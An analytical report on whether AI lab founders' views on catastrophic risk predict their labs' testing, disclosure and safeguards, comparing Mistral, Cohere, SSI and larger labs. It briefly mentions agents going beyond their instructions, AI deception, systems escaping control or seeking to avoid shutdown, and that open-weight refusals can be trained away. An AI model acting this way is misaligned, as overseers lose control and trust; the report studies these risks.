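# Whether AI lab founders' beliefs about catastrophic risk predict their labs' safety practices

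## The question, the labs and what counts as a safety practice

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or harm to a whole society. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and describes two ways one could happen. Malicious people could use a model to learn how to build a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape its makers' control and gather resources for itself. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The distinction matters because a person can take catastrophic risk seriously and still think existential risk is fanciful.

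The people who run AI companies disagree about how large these risks are. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere dismiss or play down the catastrophic ones, while Ilya Sutskever built Safe Superintelligence (SSI) around them. Whether the more worried founders run more careful labs is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer partly because outsiders can't see what a founder privately thinks. They can see only stated belief, meaning what a leader has said or signed in public.

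### The labs

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. It sells models and related services to businesses and governments, and releases many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them. Gomez founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. As a young researcher at Google, he had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Cohere sells language models to businesses and public bodies and has no mass-market chatbot.

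Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI (ABC News, *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*). Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. On its website, SSI declares "one goal and one product" and promises to protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It still had no product in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia took a large stake (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). That investment brought SSI's total reported funding to $8 billion, according to figures from The Economist cited by Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In late August, Globes reported that a first release might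 be coming (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

The report uses the larger labs as the comparison: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021; Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. It includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu where there is evidence about them.

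### Testing, disclosure and safeguards

Safety practice means what a lab does, and it falls under three heads.

The tests relevant to catastrophic risk are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give real help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could act autonomously in harmful ways. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds: question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, tasks in which the model must carry out many steps by itself, and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, researchers give people without specialist training the same task, such as drafting a plan to produce a pathogen. Half of them may use the model, and the rest have only the internet and the library. Graders score the plans, and the gap between the two groups' scores estimates how much the model adds. The comparison group matters because a model that only repeats what a search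 engine would find adds little danger. A question-and-answer test is much easier to run, because a computer can mark it, but it doesn't show whether anyone could put the knowledge to use. Two labs can therefore both truthfully claim to have tested for biological risk after doing very different amounts of work.

Disclosure is what a lab tells the public about its models and tests. The standard form is a model card, also called a system card, which is published with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. For example, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered evaluations for weapons-related capabilities, among many other topics. Outsiders can use a card to check whether a lab ran the tests it promised and how close the results came to the threshold at which it had promised to act.

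Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous capability from doing damage. Zhang and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, so it turned on a stronger tier of protection as a precaution. This made the model's weights harder to steal and the model harder to jailbreak, meaning to trick into giving forbidden help. The protection included filters that check requests and answers and block those that would assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

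Filters of this kind run on the lab's own servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without them. The model may be trained to refuse certain requests, but a user with modest skill can often train the refusals away. Google was able to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, after problems with the feature, because users reached Gemini only through Google. A lab cannot withdraw a model this way once it has released the weights, so any account of safeguards has to consider openness, whatever the founder thinks about risk.

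A lab can follow one of the three kinds of safety practice without following the others. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill in cyberattacks without publishing the results. An outsider compiling a record of safety practice would probably mark it down for both testing and disclosure. Nearly all the evidence about labs reaches the public through disclosure, so a secretive lab can look the same as a careless one. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from risk evaluations.

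### Frameworks, pledges and the European code

A frontier safety framework, or frontier safety policy, is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhang and colleagues break these policies into four elements: thresholds of dangerous capability, safety measures planned for each threshold, a commitment to run the evaluations, and emergency plans. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and worked on it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's version sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself.

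Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described the logic of safety frameworks as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place. He saw it as an advantage that people can agree to such a rule while disagreeing about whether the danger is near. That makes sense as policy, but it makes the frameworks hard to use as evidence of founders' beliefs. A founder who thinks X will never arrive can easily adopt the rule, because they don't expect to have to act on it. The rule only constrains a lab once it reaches a threshold. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has pointed out that pausing development is so expensive that labs have a strong incentive to comply superficially. A lab can also rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures proved inadequate.

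The Seoul commitments are the nearest thing to a common standard for these frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Cohere. SSI did not yet exist. The text, held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Signatories must assess risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy a model. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had added further companies by February 2025. Zhang and colleagues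 put the total at twenty and found that eight had still not published a framework.

The pledge's commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models are less capable than the leading ones can therefore argue that it has promised little.

The EU Code of Practice came a year later. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all such providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Under that chapter, a provider must write a safety framework before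 putting the model on the market. The framework must address four dangers: loss of control, sophisticated cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. The provider must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if an incident has caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and SSI are not on the list, but under the Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signatories may prove compliance with the Act by other means.

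Ranking labs by the pledges they signed would therefore put the two sceptical founders above Sutskever, who built a company around the danger. That would be misleading, because the Seoul signing came before SSI existed, and a European code about models on the market has little relevance to a company that has released none. Whether a company signs a pledge may depend more on its age, size and customers than on what its founder fears.

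### Three explanations and what each implies

If stated belief drives practice, labs whose leaders warn of catastrophe should test more, disclose more and guard their models better than labs of the same size, with the same customers, whose leaders dismiss the risk. Practices should also change when a leader changes their mind or a new leader arrives. The effect should be clearest in work that no customer pays for and no regulator demands, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon. A bank that buys a document-search tool has little reason to ask for that test.

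Commercial position means a lab's customers, funding, size and distance from the most capable models. If it drives safety practices, founders with opposite opinions who run similar businesses should behave much alike. A lab at the frontier should also do more than a smaller rival, whoever founded it, because it has more dangerous models to test, more staff to test them and more officials watching. But commercial position can also work against caution. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 had "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic cited collective action problems when it gave up its promise to pause, since no single lab wants to stop while others go on. OpenAI paused despite this pressure, so commercial pressure alone does not determine what a lab will do.

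Openness ideology is the view that releasing models openly is good in itself or makes AI safer. This explanation predicts that a lab holding the view will release weights and technical detail freely but have few of the safeguards that depend on keeping a model on the lab's own servers. Its record would be strong in some kinds of disclosure and weak in safeguards, whereas a founder's indifference to risk would more likely leave it weak in all three categories. But a lab may also release weights because it is behind and wants users, and its record would look the same.

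### Predicting and causing

A founder's belief predicts a lab's practice if knowing the belief improves guesses about the practice on average. For example, learning that an unfamiliar lab's founder has called extinction a serious possibility might help someone guess whether the lab publishes the results of bioweapons tests. The claim that belief causes practice is stronger. It means that the lab would have behaved differently if its founder had thought otherwise and everything else had stayed the same.

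A founder's beliefs could predict a lab's safety practices without causing them. For example, a founder who sells downloadable models to businesses has a commercial reason to play down catastrophe and, separately, little need to run safety tests, so the business would shape both his opinions and his lab's record. Practices can also shape beliefs, as when a lab's large testing team gives its chief executive alarming results to talk about. Beliefs could affect practices without predicting much if laws or customers pushed every lab to nearly the same level and left founders only minor decisions. The most informative test is whether knowing a founder's beliefs improves a prediction that already accounts for the lab's size, customers and release policy.

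The small number of labs limits that test. Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Three yes-or-no explanations (worried founder, frontier lab, open weights) already produce eight possible combinations, and the twelve companies are spread unevenly across them. SSI differs from Mistral in its founder's views, but it also has no customers and no released weights, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters.

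With so few labs, chance could also produce an apparent link between belief and practice. Suppose six labs, three with worried founders and three with sceptical ones, were ranked by safety practice. If belief had no connection with practice, the labs with worried founders would still take the top three places one time in twenty, because there are twenty ways to choose three places out of six. They would take first, second and either third or fourth place one time in ten. The real labs are also not independent. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever all came from OpenAI, and METR, which helped with Anthropic's first framework, published a general proposal for others to follow in the same month. Because labs copy one another, hire from one another and sign the same pledges, a dozen labs provide fewer than a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

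## What the founders have said about catastrophic risk

A leader's statements about catastrophic risk usually address three separate questions: whether the danger is real, whether it is near, and whether governments should act on it now. A founder can think a machine takeover is possible but remote, or think AI-assisted cyberattacks are a present danger and still oppose a proposed law. Mensch and Gomez sound alike in headlines, and their differences appear only when the three questions are considered separately.

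### Arthur Mensch

Mensch, who was a researcher at Google DeepMind before he started Mistral, joined the argument about risk because of a dispute over law. In a public conversation with the investor Elad Gil soon after Mistral's February 2024 partnership with Microsoft, he said he "had to speak up" the previous October because of a movement against open-source AI. In the transcript, which Gil published as *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch separated three subjects that he thought people had run together. He called existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific evidence behind it. He considered the worry that language models could help make bioweapons a matter of national security, and said it too lacked evidence. He thought the subject that deserved attention was how to control what a deployed model says and measure its biases.

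He also told Gil that generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior". He was concerned about cloned voices and deepfakes, but said Mistral had avoided them by working with text. An uplift study can directly test his claim about text.

That April Mensch told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs tasks as well as people do or better. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, reported the interview and noted that Mensch still expected workers to need retraining within about two years. By January 2026 he was describing AGI more mildly. Global Advisors' *Business news AM 1236* quotes him from the Big Technology Podcast calling it a "north star" for making systems better over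 time.

A month later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Mensch, the CEO of Mistral AI, responded to the warnings. Altman had raised the idea of an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Amodei had recently published a long essay on dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter. He called extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the real near-term danger was massive influence on how people think and vote. He added that the tools for it belonged to the same people who talked about extreme risks.

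Mensch dismisses loss of control and doubts the danger of bioweapons, but he sees a similarly broad danger in his competitors' products, the mass manipulation of voters. That would harm a whole society, which makes it a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, and the EU Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation beside weapons and loss of control.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Mensch replied "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. At the end of the month Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) also reports him saying that AI agents with many tools can do things their makers do not expect, and that companies need systems to contain them. In October he returned to France Inter.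 ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that he blamed poor design and supervision for the recent incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions. He said AI was still software running on physical machines that an operator can switch off. He saw the main risk as two or three companies controlling a technology behind much of the world's economic growth.

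Between 2024 and 2026, he went from thinking text was harmless to accepting that agents misbehave. He attributed the misbehavior to bad engineering, so his opinion of the larger danger did not change.

### Aidan Gomez

In June 2023, three months after Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems, Gomez gave a Financial Times interview that Mollman (2023) describes in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. He said a pause was "not plausibly implementable" and a takeover by a superintelligent machine exceptionally improbable. He called spending all our time debating extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He did consider other dangers real. Bot accounts that look human could flood social media and wear voters down by repetition, and patients could rely on chatbots for medical advice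 without a doctor's oversight. To counter the bots, he wanted social networks to verify that their users are people.

That October, before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, he told the Guardian that existential risk should be studied but was not a productive subject for public policy, because it could distract politicians from immediate harms.

Aidan Gomez's letter to Cohere's staff in November 2023 was angrier. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman and taken him back within days. Two of the directors behind the dismissal had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good and had recently turned much of its attention to AI safety. Brownell (2023), *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal*, quotes the letter, in which Gomez complained of "self righteousness" and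 warned that people who think only they can save humanity become willing to take "extreme actions". He was attacking the conduct of people worried about AI risk, which bears only indirectly on the size of the risk.

*Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* (Deschamps) reports that the co-founder told a Toronto technology conference in June 2024 that AI would take "a while" to exceed human abilities across the board. He described the scenario in which AI improves itself, manipulates people and seizes power as science fiction. He said he was sympathetic to those who feared it, "but I just don't think it's true."

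By September 2026 he was putting more emphasis on the danger. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere essay under his name, he wrote "I do not downplay the risks" and "AI needs guardrails". He said Cohere's systems run inside banks, telephone networks and defence ministries, where a failure can spread to critical infrastructure and national security. He also wrote that a model that finds the weak points in your code can find them in someone else's, and that attacks are becoming cheaper faster than defences improve.

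In the essay, Gomez disagrees with Amodei about who should write the rules. Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs and allowing the leading companies to coordinate, which Gomez called a cartel. He compared it to the American financial regulator's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating firms without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Issuers paid the firms to rate their bonds, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

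Two days after the essay appeared, he told an investment summit that the risks were real and needed a globally coordinated response, and that the public and governments should develop the solutions in consultation with industry. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, add that he praised President Trump's opposition to letting the companies regulate themselves. The same week, he challenged doomsday predictions at another conference, as Kervin (2026) reported in *AI companies need to show their work*.

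Gomez and Mensch both say that talk of extinction distracts people and that the American labs profit from it. Gomez accepts existential risk as a research topic but objects to making it a policy priority, whereas Mensch questions whether there is anything well defined to study. Gomez also wants governments to write guardrails. Mensch would deal with misbehaving agents through containment and monitoring, which Mistral supplies to its customers.

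### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever expressed concern about catastrophic risk before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In July 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence. They wrote that no solution yet existed for steering such a system or keeping it from going rogue.

Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced SSI in June 2024. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes their claim that safe superintelligence is "the most important technical problem of our time". Their founding statement declared superintelligence within reach and promised to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It gives no probability of disaster and does not mention extinction. In an interview remark reproduced in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*,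 Sutskever said SSI meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet companies' name for content moderation. The comparison puts the danger on the scale of a reactor accident or worse. It leaves out biased or invented answers, as GZERO Media complained.

He told Bloomberg at the time that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence, and that the company would do nothing else until then. He had softened this position by November 2025, when he said on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

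His case shows why a founder who worries about catastrophe may still move fast. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway can conclude that the safest course is to build it first. A founder who thinks nobody should build it yet would run a different company, even if both gave the same odds of catastrophe.

### The leaders of other labs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, compiles leaders' statements for its AI Safety Index, a graded comparison of AI companies. In its record, Amodei is the most consistently worried. He warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two or three years, and in 2025 he spoke of threats to "the lives of millions of people". He has repeatedly said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports his 2025 estimate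 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Altman's tone has shifted more. In 2015 he said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he asked the Senate for federal licensing, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In an essay that year, he described living through the transition to superintelligence as "impressive but manageable", though OpenAI wrote that November that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman agreed.

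Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until he moved to its parent company, Alphabet, said in 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he put AGI "a handful of years away" and described deception by AI systems as "incredibly dangerous". Musk has warned for longer than any of them, calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20%. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed Amodei's proposal, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*.

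Among the leaders of the larger labs, Zuckerberg has the views on catastrophic risk closest to Mensch's. In 2024 he described deception by AI as a "longer-term theoretical" risk and said Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. He was most worried about an untrustworthy company or hostile government having the strongest AI. But he thought the worry about bioweapons made "a lot of sense", a larger concession than Mensch made to Gil that year.

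Zhang Peng runs Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. The Institute finds almost nothing about extreme risk in the company's communications, and the main evidence about Zhang's views is a signature.

Signatures on two public statements offer a convenient test of founders' views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Sutskever signed it. Musk, Mensch, Gomez and Zuckerberg did not, though two of Musk's co-founders at xAI did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Among the chief executives of the companies it grades, the Institute credits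 only Zhang with signing. The ban would stop the main project of nearly every lab whose leader signed in 2023, including SSI. People who agree that extinction is a serious possibility can evidently disagree about whether to stop developing superintelligence.

### The three questions side by side

| Leader | Is the risk real? | Is it near? | Should policy act on it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensch (Mistral) | Mass influence on opinion: yes. Loss of control and extinction: no | Influence on voters: yes. Extreme risks: "science fiction" | Not on extreme risks. Opposes a slowdown |
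| Gomez (Cohere) | Cyberattack and infrastructure failure: yes. Takeover: exceptionally improbable | Cyberattack: yes. AI better than people at everything: "a while" (2024) | Wants guardrails from governments. Opposes making extinction the priority |
| Sutskever (SSI) | Yes, on the scale of nuclear accidents | Superintelligence "within reach" (2024), or five to twenty years to human-level learning (2025) | Has said little. Treats safety mainly as a technical problem |
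| Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes, including extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Yes, with a milder tone in 2025 | Superintelligence perhaps within "a couple of years" (2026) | For licensing in 2023, against prior approval in 2025, for a slower pace in 2026 |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Yes, including extinction | AGI in a few years | Yes |
| Musk (xAI) | Yes, including extinction | Yes | Yes |
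| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Bioweapons and concentrated power: yes. Deception by AI: theoretical | Not the existential part | Shows little urgency |
| Zhang (Z.ai) | Yes, judging by his signature | Unstated | Ban superintelligence for now |

A few entries in the table are judgement calls. Altman's last entry depends on the year, and Zhang's row rests largely on one signature. But no leader in the table denies every large danger. They disagree most sharply about loss of control, and without that disagreement the first column would look almost uniform. A study that sorted founders into "worried" and "unworried" would therefore lose most of what distinguishes Gomez from Mensch. It would also group Sutskever with Zhang, although Sutskever is building what Zhang has asked governments to forbid.

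### Whose interests the statements serve

Statements like these are poor evidence of belief if the speaker profits from making them. Mensch raised this concern about his rivals in his October interview, arguing that some large AI companies have an incentive to stress the technology's dangers because doing so would reduce competition. Gomez makes the same charge, calling the big labs' proposals a cartel.

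Commentators have suggested other motives. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists some that a cynic might suspect behind the calls for a slowdown, including relief from a ruinously expensive race and a wish to head off outside regulation, but concludes that regulating the industry is right anyway. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* attributes the warnings to a mix of legitimate concern and financial interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and talk of all-powerful models builds excitement. In 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. A writer in Undark suggested that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is easier for executives than dealing with the harm their products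 already do.

These accusations are hard to reconcile, because Mensch thinks the warnings lead to rules that shut out small firms, while Nature's editorial says they prevent regulation. They could both be true only if the warnings led to strict rules for future superintelligence but none for today's products. In that case, judging a lab's motive would require looking at what it asks lawmakers for as well as its warnings.

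In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the theory that warnings about extinction are marketing by counting which technology leaders gave them. If the warnings helped the industry, its richest companies should have promoted them most, but he found that most of their chiefs played down the risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training large models, said he had never worried about the technology. Musk was the only current leader of a giant technology firm to say outright that AI could end humanity. Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, the reverse of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. One lab employee told him that the founders' concern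 was usually genuine in private.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign of fear. It is weaker evidence against Mensch's narrower charge, which concerns the few companies that sell the most capable models and might gain from rules that less advanced competitors could not meet. Those companies' interests have also changed since 2024. Axios reports that many people took an Anthropic scientist's warning in September 2026 for "fear marketing", as it came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. The oldest statements are harder to explain by commercial interest. Musk was warning the public in 2014, before OpenAI or xAI existed. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded.

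The same suspicion applies to the people who dismiss the risk. Hogg observed in 2024 that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain why he dismissed the darker possibilities. Mensch told Gil that he entered the debate because he thought open-source AI was under threat. Mistral has just raised €3 billion to catch up with its rivals and would lose from a slowdown, and TecnoAndroid read "Don't pace" in that light. Even the dangers Mensch accepts suit his business. Concentration and foreign influence are reasons to buy from a European supplier, and Mistral sells monitoring to firms worried about misbehaving agents. Gomez's examples also suit Cohere, which sells reliability to banks and ministries.

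Zuckerberg is the clearest example of a founder who may have had strategic reasons to dismiss the risk. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by rushing into AI. This shows that he cared about the effect of voicing such fears, but it doesn't prove that he privately shared them.

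Founders with a stake in what they say may still be sincere and right. Outsiders can learn more from statements that go against a founder's interests, for reasons covered by the theory of costly signals in the next section, or from views that stay the same when those interests change. Mensch's record offers little of either. He has said much the same about extreme risk since 2024, but he has been running a company trying to catch up with its rivals that whole time, so conviction and convenience explain his consistency equally well. Gomez's 2026 concession that the risks are real is slightly better evidence, since he made it while attacking the people who warn of them most loudly. Sutskever gave up revenue by refusing to sell a product in the meantime, though investors have covered the cost.

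### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Some founders may doubt catastrophic risk because they have never studied the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI researchers in general, gives this idea some support. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about a hundred doctoral students, some of his own contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. He received 111 replies. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

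Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again.

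Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can turn them off if they behave badly. The other expected AI to become an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, and those least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned.

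Mensch's October remarks, that AI is software and operators can switch it off, match the first cluster almost word for word, but he may have reached that view for different reasons. The survey contains no evidence about founders, and nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not answer, so those with strong opinions may be over-represented. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. They know the vocabulary because the danger is their job, and the averages Field reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that as few as seven people produced them.

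The direction of cause is also unclear. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about instrumental convergence, and people who don't may never do so. Someone may also know the argument without recognising the term. Ignorance is a particularly weak explanation for Mensch's and Gomez's scepticism, because both have had ample opportunity to hear the case for worry from people who understand it. Mensch came from DeepMind, whose co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg both signed the 2023 extinction statement. Gomez took investment from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent scientists warning of extinction, and founded Cohere with Hinton's former protégé Nick Frosst.

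## Why a founder's beliefs might or might not shape a company

Management researchers have argued for decades about how much it matters who runs a company. Their evidence comes from ordinary firms, but it is the best guide to how a founder's opinion of catastrophic risk could affect what a lab tests. The case that leaders matter rests on upper echelons theory. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that the backgrounds of a firm's top managers partly predict its strategic choices and performance.

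The theory grew out of the idea of bounded rationality, as Bekos and Chari (2026) explain in *Upper Echelons Theory*. People cannot take in or weigh everything that bears on a decision, and a chief executive receives more reports and warnings than anyone could read. Values and experience therefore affect what the executive notices, then how the executive interprets it, and so what the firm does.

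Suppose a lab's staff find that a new model gives some help with growing a pathogen. A founder who fears bioweapons will probably have asked for the test, and may read the result as a reason to fund a full uplift study. A founder who thinks text never enables serious harm, a view Mensch expressed to Gil in 2024, may not have asked for the test at all. If someone shows him the result, he may conclude that the model gave no more help than a search engine. In either case he hardly considers the safety question, so he never has to decide against safety.

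### How much room a leader has

Other scholars think executives decide much less, because firms resist change and copy one another, so most chief executives would end up doing much the same thing. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to reconcile the two positions with the concept of managerial discretion, the latitude an executive has, which depends on the industry, the organisation and the executive personally. *Managerial Discretion*, by Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler, lists inertia, social norms and the firm's environment as the forces that narrow it. On this view, leaders should matter most where owners, rivals and the law constrain them least.

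AI lab founders often face unusually little pressure from owners. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and investors have put billions into Sutskever's company, which has nothing to sell. But employees also constrain founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Any lab depends on a few hundred people whom its rivals would gladly hire, so a founder needs policies that those people will accept, whether or not the founder worries about catastrophic risk.

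Law and customers set a minimum for a lab's safety practices. Mistral must comply with the EU AI Act regardless of Mensch's opinion of extreme risk, and Cohere must meet a bank's security requirements regardless of Gomez's. Money and competition limit how far a founder can go above that minimum. Founders' beliefs should matter most in the voluntary work between these limits, such as testing for bioweapons uplift. Small labs may have less room for this work than large ones, since an uplift study takes staff and months they may not have.

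### What studies of ordinary firms have found

The closest parallel to the question about AI founders is *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013), which examined whether liberal chief executives run firms with more corporate social responsibility (CSR). CSR means voluntary action that benefits people other than the owners. The study classified the politics of 249 chief executives by their donations in the ten years before they took the job, then compared those donations with their firms' CSR records.

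Firms with liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility (CSR) than firms with conservative ones, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power, as the concept of discretion implies. Liberals also kept up CSR after poor financial results, while conservatives tended to cut it back. In Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), the researchers describe the conservatives as "fair weather supporters".

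The study measures executives' beliefs by their donations before they took office, because some of their later giving serves the company. Founders' statements can also serve the company, so they have the same problem as a measure of belief. The result on poor performance also suggests a test for AI labs. If a founder's worry about catastrophe really influences the lab, the lab should keep doing safety testing when it is short of money or falling behind.

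Some later studies, however, found that a chief executive's politics did not predict CSR. *Red, blue, and purple firms* found that the political donations of employees at Fortune 500 companies did predict it, and the effect appeared stronger in firms that depend heavily on skilled staff. AI labs are an extreme case, so a lab's caution might come from its researchers as much as from its founder. The two influences are hard to separate because leaders affect who works around them. *Selection or Socialization* (2025) followed 823 American firms from 2000 to 2022 and found that top management teams became more politically alike under strongly partisan chief executives.

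Markus Fitza raised a more basic objection, that much of what researchers credit to chief executives is luck. *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) examined the standard method, which splits the differences in firms' performance into shares for the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. The chief executive's share is called the "CEO effect". According to Carrier Management (2015), Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that chance could account for most of the CEO effect.

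Chance alone can make chief executives appear to influence profits. If profits varied entirely at random from year to year and every chief executive served four years, their average profits would still differ because some would be luckier than others. An analyst who grouped the profits by chief executive would attribute about a quarter of the variation to them, because averaging four random numbers removes only three-quarters of the variance.

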